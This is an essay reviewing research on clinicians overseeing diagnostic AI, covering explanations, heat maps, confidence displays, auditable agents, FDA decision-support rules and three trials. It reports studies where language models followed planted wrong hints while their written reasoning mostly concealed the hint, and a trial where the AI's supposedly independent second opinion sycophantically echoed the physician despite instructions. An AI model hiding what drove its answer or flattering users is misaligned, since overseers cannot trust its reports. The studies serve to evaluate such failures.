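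An explanation can improve a clinician's accuracy only if it affects her differently when the AI is wrong than when it is right. A fluent rationale for a wrong diagnosis may be just as convincing as one for a right diagnosis. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite an earlier study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations written by a language model made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors.

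The best-known experiment on this question is the one with biased predictions mentioned earlier, which Jabbour and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Each clinician assessed written cases with chest X-rays, some without AI and some with predictions from either an ordinary model or a deliberately biased one. One biased model attributed the problem to pneumonia whenever the patient was at least 80 years old. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

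The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 with them, a difference of about two points that could easily be chance. Bokov and colleagues write that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. The biased model's heat maps marked areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, which was a reason to distrust the model, but most clinicians evidently didn't recognize it as one.

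Later work gives little reason to expect more from heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The gain from the prediction was significant, but the further gain from the heat map was not. In another, 97 clinicians rated heat maps highly for clarity and trustworthiness. That survey measured whether clinicians liked the explanations, and a persuasive but useless explanation would also score well.

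An explanation may also fail when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* describes research by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", in which a clinician forms a wrong view, the AI agrees, and she stops looking. They estimated that this happens in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are. Explanations did not meaningfully reduce it, which makes sense because a clinician has little reason to check the reasoning behind a conclusion she already holds.

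Some studies report better decisions with explanations, but the strength of this evidence depends on their design. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, every piece of AI advice was correct, so anything that made participants follow it could have raised their accuracy. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* offers better evidence in favour. On some radiology reports, both the AI and unaided readers were wrong, yet readers moved to the right answer once they saw an explanation for the AI's wrong one. The explanation seems to have made them think again. They were laypeople, though, and a radiologist working through many reports may be less inclined to reflect.

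A good way to test whether clinicians use the content of an explanation is to give them a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test. The researchers kept the AI's suggested insulin dose but shuffled the reasons, so that the explanation credited the wrong patient features, and they didn't tell the clinicians. If clinicians become just as confident with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the content of the explanation isn't affecting their confidence. The test used only ten cases, so it was a pilot at best, but developers could easily repeat it with any tool that displays reasons.

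### Confidence that clinicians can use

A clinician can use a confidence figure to decide where to spend her time, provided it is calibrated. In a calibrated system, the stated probabilities match the results, so about 90% of the outputs given 90% confidence are right. A system can be well calibrated in the hospital that tested it and overconfident in another with different patients. A language model may write "most likely" without having calculated a probability.

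Clinicians may ignore even a good estimate of the AI's uncertainty. In Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues' *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (2026), 12 clinicians worked through complex written cases, talked about what they were doing and gave their views on different displays. They disliked probabilistic language and multilayered displays. When they used a language model freely, they tended to scan its text for one cue that confirmed what they thought, then moved on. They compared and criticised the AI's reasoning more readily when it was laid out visually. The study can't show that any display improved their decisions, but it suggests that clinicians may not read a careful paragraph about uncertainty.

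The second Lahore trial, in which doctors did better with the traffic light and benchmark score, is probably the closest thing so far to a controlled clinical test of displayed uncertainty. It may have helped that the traffic light did not come from the model that gave the advice, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The display's simplicity may have mattered too. A doctor can take in a red light while reading the diagnosis, but to interpret "probability 0.62" she has to know whether that number is unusual for the system.

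### A laboratory value and a heat map

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two computer scientists, argued in 2023 that explanations rarely help people outperform an AI unless they make its answer easier to verify. On this view, a maze solver should show its route, because people can trace a route faster than they can find one. An explanation that still leaves a person to solve the whole problem herself can make her feel better informed, but it doesn't help her catch errors.

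For example, a language model might suggest acute pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, and cite a raised level of the enzyme lipase in that morning's blood test. If the citation links to the laboratory record, the doctor can confirm in perhaps ten seconds that the value exists, belongs to this patient and is well above normal. Without the link, finding the value might take her a minute and a half. Over 60 such outputs, the links would reduce the checking from 90 minutes to ten. Looking up the source also exposed the errors in the experiment on business briefs.

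A heat map over a suspected bleed saves the radiologist some work by showing her where to look in a scan with hundreds of images, but she still has to decide whether the bright patch is blood, calcium or an artefact of the scanner. The colour doesn't help her decide and may hide the texture she needs to see. When the software reports no bleeding, the heat map gives her nothing to check, so she has to read the whole scan to verify the answer, as she would without the software.

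The argument holds for this example, but it needs two qualifications. First, a true citation can support a wrong conclusion. Lipase also rises in other conditions, and a model could cite the one result that favours pancreatitis and omit a scan that suggests another diagnosis. The link lets the doctor quickly check the cited fact but not the selection of facts, so the doctor also needs to see the important evidence against the diagnosis. Second, the word "only" is too strong, because the lay readers who corrected themselves after seeing an explanation for a wrong prediction seem to have benefited from a prompt to reconsider. For a clinician with half a minute, though, quicker checking is the more dependable benefit.

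### Does the written reasoning reflect what produced the answer?

Language models can write out their reasoning step by step, a practice known as chain of thought. This text is a faithful explanation only if it reflects what actually produced the output. It is natural to assume that it does, because it looks like a doctor's notes, but a rationale can be medically sound and still be unfaithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compares this to a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student may do well in a multiple-choice exam without being able to work out the diagnosis.

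Researchers have to change something and see whether the answer and the rationale respond, because they can't establish faithfulness just by reading the rationale more carefully. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro this way on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out the material behind one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

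A model could use every step of its reasoning and still give the same answer when any one step is removed, just as a good doctor who used five signs to diagnose pneumonia would still diagnose it from any four. The researchers accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter. They also report that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right ones wrong, which they take as a sign that the reasoning was added after the fact. But the models had few wrong answers to correct (ChatGPT had only eight), and overall accuracy fell by one to five percentage points.

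Their experiment with hints is harder to explain away. The researchers added a line to each question stating that an incorrect option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Because the researchers had added the hint themselves, they knew what had changed most of the answers. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. An automatic search for mentions may have missed some subtle ones, but it would have had to miss a great many to change the conclusion.

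In a hospital, the hint could be a referral letter that suggests migraine. If the model follows the letter and then writes a page about the patient's headache pattern, the radiologist may think she has a second opinion when she may only have the referring doctor's opinion reworded. A list of the model's inputs would at least show her that the letter was among them.

A larger study, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models' written reasoning changes when the facts of a question change. The researchers edited questions from four medical benchmarks, for instance by changing a patient's sex, reversing a negation or replacing "acute" with "chronic". When they changed one question to ask which drug prevents chronic rather than acute mountain sickness, a model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Among the models whose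 reasoning the researchers could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit in 72.9% of cases. Accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers corrupted the written steps or asked for an answer without any steps.

The 72.9% does not measure how many answers were wrong or unfaithful. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so a model was usually right to keep its answer. A doctor might also leave a patient's sex out of her reasoning if it made no difference. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and newer systems may do better. A low rate is not necessarily a good sign either, since the model that registered the edits most often was also the least accurate, with 24% of its answers correct. Still, a clinician should worry when the rationale names a condition that the question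 no longer mentions.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to faithfulness. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* reports that correct answers often came with less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones, possibly because a model can answer an easy question without using the steps it writes. It also reports that a model could give the same answer repeatedly while its reasons varied. Hospitals therefore can't treat good test results or agreement between several runs as evidence that a model used the reasons it gave.

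*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness, or how accurately a model's written reasoning reflects the way it reached its answer, the clearest gap in the field. The review found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal representations, the patterns of numbers from which it computes an answer.

A doctor can still use an unfaithful rationale if she treats it as an argument and checks it. If the lipase is very high, the pain is typical and no other finding conflicts with pancreatitis, the diagnosis has good support however the model arrived at it. But she can't safely use the rationale to predict how the model will behave with the next patient, or to rule out that the model relied on the referral letter. Those uses require faithfulness and, at present, tests in which somebody changes the input.

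### Records of an agent's decisions

An agent offers more opportunities for such tests because it makes many small decisions. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, Decision2Care, that doesn't write out its reasoning. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every available option, and a separate program applies fixed rules, such as ordering a test if the probability that the patient needs it reaches 0.5. The system records the question, the information available at that point, the probabilities and the rule, so a reviewer can repeat any decision.

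The researchers ran the system on the records of 546 past emergency admissions. One patient had pain in the upper abdomen soon after an operation to remove the gallbladder. From the history alone, the system gave a probability of 0.89 to inflammation of the gallbladder, even though it had been removed, and 0.05 to pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The probability of a clot rose to 0.45 after a CT scan of the abdomen and 0.96 after one of the chest. A reviewer can see the early mistake and the scan that corrected it in the record, but can't see why the system first gave such a high probability to an implausible diagnosis.

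Because a full work-up takes about two seconds, the researchers could also remove a result and repeat the diagnosis. Removing the results for lipase and a related enzyme lowered accuracy in patients with pancreatitis by 54 percentage points, while removing any other source of information made no difference. This is much better evidence of what the system relied on than a language model's mention of lipase.

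The same method helped to explain errors. The system was wrong in 71 cases, and in four of them its confidence was at least 0.70. Bao and colleagues traced each of these four errors to a single imaging report, after which the system's confidence had jumped. When they removed the report, the system gave the correct diagnosis in three of the cases. In the fourth, the patient had pancreatitis, but the system had never ordered a lipase test. Adding the test result didn't change the diagnosis but reduced the confidence to 0.62.

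The researchers knew the right diagnoses when they looked for the faulty reports, but a doctor on shift would not. The agent also answered an average of 233 questions per case, and reading them at two seconds each would take her almost eight minutes. A complete record is useful for investigating an error afterwards, but too long for routine approval. Software could shorten it by removing each result in turn and showing the doctor, for example, that the diagnosis depends entirely on one ultrasound report. She could then spend her minute on that report and the images behind it.

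This kind of record comes with a loss of accuracy. Decision2Care diagnosed 86.5% of cases correctly, compared with 91.7% for the best of three language-model agents. Its confidence was also less reliable when the evidence was misleading. It was normally correct in 98.5% of cases above its confidence threshold, but this fell to 84.3% when the researchers replaced the decisive results with normal ones, although far fewer cases then passed the threshold. The study used old patient records, so the agent could not order a harmful test or start an unnecessary drug.

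Clinicians seem to expect agents to give them more to check. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The interviewees hoped for less routine administration but expected extra work in monitoring the systems, verifying the systems' actions and handling exceptions. Most hospitals don't yet have such systems, but these expectations seem realistic given the 233 questions.

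### The American test of independent review

In the United States, access to the basis of an output also affects whether software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms and test results, and it must support or advise health professionals. It must also enable them to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

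The FDA's current guidance on these criteria, dated January 29, 2026, is not legally binding, but it shows developers how the agency interprets the law. Under the first criterion, the FDA treats any software that analyses a medical image as a device, so better heat maps would not exempt the head-scan software from regulation. The review criterion matters mainly for risk scores and language models that work from the patient's record.

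According to the full text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends that developers identify the system's inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated it, and report its results and limitations. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data, and the agency thinks it helps to show clinicians how the logic applied to that patient. These recommendations cover evidence, reasons and tested limits fairly well. They don't specifically include a confidence figure or a test of whether an explanation reflects how the system reached its output, so a language model's fluent rationale might appear to show the logic when it does not.

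Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the FDA's criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendation. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a public briefing, officials gave the example of a score that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or similar event. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such a score if it looks at future risk in general and meets the other conditions, but a score that predicts an event in the next 24 hours remains a device. When software fails the criterion, the FDA oversees it as a device rather than banning it. This oversight is sensible when the clinician can't do much checking herself.

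Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, and the National Law Review observes that the term could cover many areas of health care. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The pathology experiment only partly supports this. Its ten-second countdown made experts rely more on the AI, but wrong advice did not lead them across the treatment threshold more often.

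A bigger gap is that the FDA's test depends on how urgent the decision is, not on the clinician's workload. Choosing a long-term treatment for kidney disease is not urgent, so software that recommends one can pass. But if the clinic gives a doctor 30 seconds per recommendation, she doesn't have time to compare the inputs with the record, consider what is missing and read how the guideline applies. She is short of time, like a doctor in an emergency, but the law assumes that she can independently review the basis for the recommendation.

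She could learn the system's validation results and known failures before the clinic starts. She would still have to review the patient's own evidence within the 30 seconds. That may be possible for a simple recommendation if the display shows two or three linked facts and a clear warning about missing data, but not if it shows a page of rationale. The guidance advises developers to avoid information overload and put the most relevant information first, and it says that some may need to test whether clinicians can use the display. Developers could plant errors in that test and give clinicians only as much time as they would have in an ordinary clinic.

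## Ways of dividing the diagnostic work, tested in trials

A clinician's time, authority and access to the AI's reasoning depend partly on how she and the AI divide the work. Three recent trials each tested a division that keeps a clinician on every case. In an American trial, physicians and an AI both gave an opinion on the same written cases. In a simulation by Google, an AI interviewed the patient and a physician later signed off on its plan. In Kenyan clinics, an AI checked clinicians' notes while they saw patients as usual. None of the researchers planted errors, so the trials are better evidence of how well each arrangement works as a whole than of how often errors are caught.

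### An AI opinion before or after the physician's own

In an earlier trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone, possibly because they prompted it badly. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore gave GPT-4 standing instructions that made it follow a fixed procedure. They used the same cases and scoring scheme as the earlier trial.

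Seventy US physicians took part. Nearly all were in internal medicine, and 39 were residents. Each had an hour for up to six written cases drawn from real patients, and together they completed 254. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing whose it was.

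In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and saw its suggestions before writing their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as PubMed and Google. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the AI's output, and revised or kept their answers.

The system combined the two opinions in a table that listed each candidate diagnosis, whether it came from the physician, the AI or both, and a short critique of the evidence for it. The AI-second group got this table automatically, while the AI-first group could choose whether to look at it. Physicians in both groups could then ask the system about anything.

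| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Physicians with the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Physicians with the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently the rounded median.)

Physicians did significantly better with the AI in either order. The gap of three percentage points between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial had the power to detect only a gap of about ten percentage points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference. But that part was worth only four of the test's 19 points, so the difference amounts to about a third of a point per case.

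The AI was better than the physicians at these cases, so a physician who moved towards its answer usually scored higher. These scores don't show that anchoring is harmless, because anchoring on an AI that was wrong half the time could have lowered them. Still, cognitive forcing also failed to help in the heart-sound experiment, so there is little evidence so far that answering first is enough to improve a clinician's diagnoses.

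In the AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the physician saw the AI's opinion and fell in 8%. That is a good ratio, but some of the gain may have come simply from taking a second look, because no group of physicians reviewed their answers without the AI.

It is also unclear whether the table of combined opinions helped. The AI-first group could skip it and did at least as well, and the system failed to show it in 10% of the AI-second cases. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the earlier trial to the tailored design. The improvement may instead have come from requiring every physician to paste the whole case into the AI, so that they all saw a complete answer to it. The participants were also more used to such tools. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

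### A second opinion that had seen the first

The AI's second opinion was much less independent than the design intended. Everett and colleagues compared the lists of diagnoses in a sample of 58 cases. When the AI had already seen the physician's answers, its list included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. The model had standing instructions to disregard what the physician wrote. Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

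A physician who overlooks a disease is therefore more likely to get a second opinion that misses it too. She may also take the agreement as confirmation, and nearly all participants said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own list. The problem looks technically simple to fix. The software could send the case to the model before the physician's answer reaches it, and hide the output until she has finished. The two opinions would then be independent, and she would spend no extra time.

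The physicians worked under good conditions for oversight. They took about ten and a half minutes per case when they saw the AI's opinion first and eleven and a half when they saw it second, a difference that was not significant. They could reject any of the AI's suggestions, and they had the complete case to check them against. One physician noticed that the AI had reported a fever in a patient whose temperature was only 99.6°F (37.6°C). In a clinic, somebody must first collect the facts of the case by questioning and examining the patient and choosing tests, but this trial did not include that work.

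### An AI interview with a physician's sign-off

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a Google system that runs on the company's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text chat and drafts a diagnosis and plan, which a physician reviews later.

The interview begins with a general history. Once the system has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses, it asks questions to tell them apart. At the end it summarises what the patient has said, asks for corrections and explains that a physician will look at the transcript. It must not give individual medical advice, meaning any diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. A separate component screens each message for such advice before the patient sees it, and can revise the message up to three times. When one patient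 asked whether the problem could be cancer, the system acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

The system then writes a SOAP note, which has four standard parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and observations (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient with the diagnosis and next steps.

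The physician sees the transcript, the note and the drafted message side by side on one screen. She can edit any part of the note or message before she either releases the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis until the physician has decided. This is a fairly strong form of sign-off, because the physician can check the draft against the patient's own words without opening another program.

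In the test, actors played patients in 60 scenarios, repeating each one with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who in the United States often work under a physician's supervision. Each of the two comparison groups had 20 clinicians, who had to follow the AI's rules: interview the patient by text, give no advice, then write the note and the message. Twenty physicians with more experience signed off the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and a further 19 physicians judged the results.

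| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct (automated rating) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message released, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after sign-off | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The AI also asked about more of the warning signs that the scenario writers considered important (64%, against 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians), and the actors preferred talking to it. Despite the high release rate, the judges approved of the signing physician's decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases, and in a smaller share of the others. In 43% of the g-AMIE cases, they thought the physician had not edited the patient's message appropriately.

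### What the sign-off added

The judges rated each draft before and after editing, so the study shows what a sign-off adds. Editing added little to the diagnostic quality of g-AMIE's drafts. The percentages in the paper imply that it improved diagnostic quality in four of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Editing improved the diagnostic quality of drafts by early-career physicians in 12 scenarios, and of drafts by nurse practitioners and physician assistants in ten.

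The arithmetic of review predicts a result like this when the drafts are good. Vedadi and colleagues mention a related statistical explanation, regression towards the mean, since ratings that start out high have more room to fall. They also point out that many edits fixed problems that the ratings captured poorly, such as invented details or a missing instruction to seek urgent care. From a qualitative reading, they report that the physicians consistently corrected invented details. In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely, an error that a physician could not have detected from the note alone.

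The sign-off may therefore have made care safer without improving the scores. Testing this would require a study with planted errors, and this interface would suit such a study well.

Signing off a case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study of the same AI. That saving is useful, but sign-off still took much longer than the half-minute approvals that some hospital schedules would require. The comparison is also between two separate studies, and typing to a patient is probably slower than talking to one, so the saving over an ordinary visit may be smaller. Cases from g-AMIE took slightly longer to sign off than those from the clinicians, probably because its notes were much longer. The physicians found reviewing and editing hard work.

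In interviews, some physicians said they lacked flexible ways to escalate a case or contact the patient themselves. They could reject a draft but couldn't settle a doubt with a quick question. Their interpretive access was good for a case of this kind, since they had the full transcript and the AI's reasons for its list of diagnoses. They often deleted those reasons to shorten the note.

Vedadi and colleagues warn that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do, because the workflow was built around an AI and the clinicians had no training in it. Physicians learn to think aloud about a diagnosis with the patient, so a ban on sharing it may disrupt how they take a history. The study also had no group of physicians who saw patients, talked freely and decided for themselves. It therefore shows that an AI can prepare cases for sign-off better than clinicians working under the AI's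 rules, but not whether patients would be better off than with an ordinary appointment.

### Automatic checks during ordinary consultations

The Kenyan trial avoids most of these problems because it took place in working clinics with real patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report on 9,691 patients seen at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The patients saw clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with an AI tool and 51 to work without it. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer who used the tool with one patient would probably remember its advice when seeing the next patient without it.

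The tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o and was part of the clinics' electronic record. The officer saw the patient and typed her notes as usual. The software automatically sent them to the model and showed a green signal if it found no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), a study of nearly 40,000 earlier visits in the same network, describes the tool as a safety net designed to add as little mental burden as possible. Red was a warning about the officer's own notes, not about the AI's advice as in the second Lahore trial.

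Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, officers had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis they recorded (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). Ratings for the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes improved by similar amounts.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to more advanced care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the tool, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted figures differ in direction, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example,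 supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the others.

This result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. Most patients in primary care recover regardless of what the clinician writes down, and two weeks is too short for a missed case of high blood pressure to do visible harm. Agweyu and colleagues cite a calculation that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and admissions.

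But the improvement in diagnosis is also less certain than the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* suggests. The panel of physicians rated records, and the software let officers copy its suggestions into those records, so higher ratings may reflect better decisions or only better descriptions of the same decisions. For particular decisions, the trial found no significant improvement in antibiotic and malaria prescriptions or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, so the trial could have missed a real benefit.

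### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts, and the results look very different from those of the experiments with planted errors. The panel rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified only 28.4% of the time.

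The officers completely rejected at least 16% of the recommendations that the panel approved. They rejected 232 of the 1,000 recommendations, and the panel had approved all but 82. Even if the officers rejected all 82 of those, they also rejected 150 of the 918 that the panel approved. An officer may have had reasons that the panel couldn't see in the record, such as a patient who refused a test. Still, anyone checking only for automation bias in these clinics would have missed these rejections.

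The officers had close to ideal authority, since they could accept, change or ignore any suggestion and the trial added no incentives or penalties. This freedom lets officers protect patients from the few bad alerts, but good alerts have no effect if a tired or unconvinced officer ignores them. A clinic could ask officers for a one-line reason when they dismiss a red alert, but not a yellow one. It is not known whether this would help, and too many requests would make the tool a nuisance.

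Time was tighter than in the other two trials. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, which had to cover the patient, the notes and any alerts. But the officers had a great advantage in interpretive access because the patient was still in the room. If the AI flagged a diagnosis, the officer could ask another question or examine the patient again, which a physician signing off a transcript hours later cannot do.

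Other clinics may get different results. The trial took place in a single private, urban network that already audited its clinicians' work, which probably left less room for improvement. GPT-4o is also well behind current models. OpenAI gave the network computing credits and technical advice, but according to the paper it had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

### Do clinician and AI together beat the better of the two?

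Earlier studies reported much more favourable results than these trials. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, including 88 on diagnosis. About 86% reported positive results. Strong and colleagues caution against reading this as an estimate of how well collaboration works. A study could count as positive because users liked the system, and 54 of the 140 made no measured comparison between clinicians with and without AI. Few looked at what happened to patients. Even among the 26 studies of treatment decisions, only four judged success by patients' clinical outcomes. The Kenyan trial is valuable mainly because it measured those outcomes, although the results were disappointing.

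Of the 67 diagnostic studies in the review that compared clinicians with and without AI, 36 also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 can show whether AI helps clinicians, but they can't show synergy because they don't report whether clinicians with AI did better than the AI alone.

Peng Liu and colleagues made that comparison in a 2025 analysis of 52 clinical studies. According to the abstract, reproduced in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, AI can improve clinicians' performance, but the two together rarely achieve full complementarity, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy. The benefit was greater when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time. This fits the slight advantage of the AI-first group in the American trial, with the same caution that seeing the AI's answer early helps most when that answer is usually right. In Hindustan Times' *AI is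 neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. His figures seem to come from the same analysis.

An article in Medical Economics argues that once an AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, bringing a physician back into that task tends to make outcomes worse. It cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, which found that combining people with AI improved results where people had been better than the AI and worsened them where the AI had been better.

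The three trials support this only in part. In the American trial, physicians with the AI scored two to five points lower than the AI alone, but the difference was not significant and the comparison used only 30 AI answers to six cases. In the Google study, editing made the AI's diagnoses worse more often than better, although it helped with recommendations for follow-up. Both results are scores on simulated cases, so they do not show that patient outcomes got worse.

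The clinicians in these experiments also had little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses all 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and argues that its pessimistic result comes from study designs that paid too little attention to human learning. The objection is fair for the American trial, in which physicians used the system for an hour, and for the Google study, in which nobody trained the physicians who signed off. A radiologist who works with the same software for a year and finds out which of her overrides were right might do considerably better, though she might also start to check less. The Kenyan officers used their tool for up to 12 weeks, but the published results don't show whether they got better at telling good alerts from bad ones.

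A more basic problem with comparing clinicians to "the AI alone" is that the AI relied on people for at least some of its evidence. In the American trial, it received a finished case description containing the history, examination and test results that clinicians had gathered, and its 87% depends on that work. The Google system took its own history, but from actors who could report their own examination findings. In Kenya, the AI had nothing to read until the officer typed something. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound when she listened to an infant's heart. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult with the catch and says she would have missed it on any other day. The software may have prompted her to look more closely, but it could not listen to the heart itself. The case for letting an AI handle some patients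 without a clinician is therefore strongest where the evidence is already complete when the software receives it, as with a scan or a slide, and much weaker where someone still has to gather it.

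## Delegating whole cases to the AI

Because no clinician examines a delegated case, the patient's safety depends on which cases the hospital delegates, how it tested the software on such cases beforehand, and how it checks the results afterwards.

Delegation can still be the better choice for patients, because review takes time that other patients need and doesn't always reduce errors.

### When to delegate

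A hospital should delegate a kind of case when the AI's expected cost of error is below the expected cost of error for the clinician and AI together plus the cost of the review. The expected cost of error is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it does. If every error does the same harm L and a review costs c, the earlier error arithmetic turns this rule into

L × [e·d − (1 − e)·w] < c

The left side is the harm that review prevents in an average case, minus the harm the clinician causes by wrongly changing correct outputs. If her changes cause more harm than they prevent, the left side is negative and the hospital should delegate even if her time costs nothing.

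Suppose the head-scan software rates 4,000 scans as clearly normal, but two of them show a bleed. Suppose also that a radiologist who reviewed them all would find one of the bleeds and raise no false alarms. At two minutes per scan, the review would take her 133 hours. If she could find two or three missed bleeds by spending those hours on more doubtful scans, delegation would help patients. If the hospital cut staff instead, patients would lose one diagnosis and the hospital would save money.

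The hospital needs values of e, d and w for the cases it plans to delegate, not averages over all cases. The AI's error rate on these cases should be very low, which makes it hard to measure. If a hospital tests 500 scans that the software rates as clearly normal and finds no missed bleeds, it can be 95% confident only that the software misses a bleed in fewer than about one in 170 such scans. To show that the rate is below one in 2,000, the hospital needs about 6,000 such scans with no misses, and someone has to establish the right answer for each.

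The expected cost also doesn't show how errors cluster. A tired radiologist may make mistakes with her own patients for an afternoon, but a faulty software update could miss bleeds in every hospital that installs it. A cautious hospital might therefore keep some clinician review even where the rule narrowly favours delegation.

### What happens to the time saved

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 scans, of which 10 show disease. The AI clears 600, including one that shows disease. In the same total time, radiologists can now spend five minutes on each of the remaining 400 scans, instead of two minutes on each of the 1,000.

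The AI is correct on 99.8% of the scans it clears, but disease is so rare that a hospital clearing 600 scans at random would be correct on 99% of them. It is more useful to compare what the AI misses with what the radiologists would have missed if they had read every scan.

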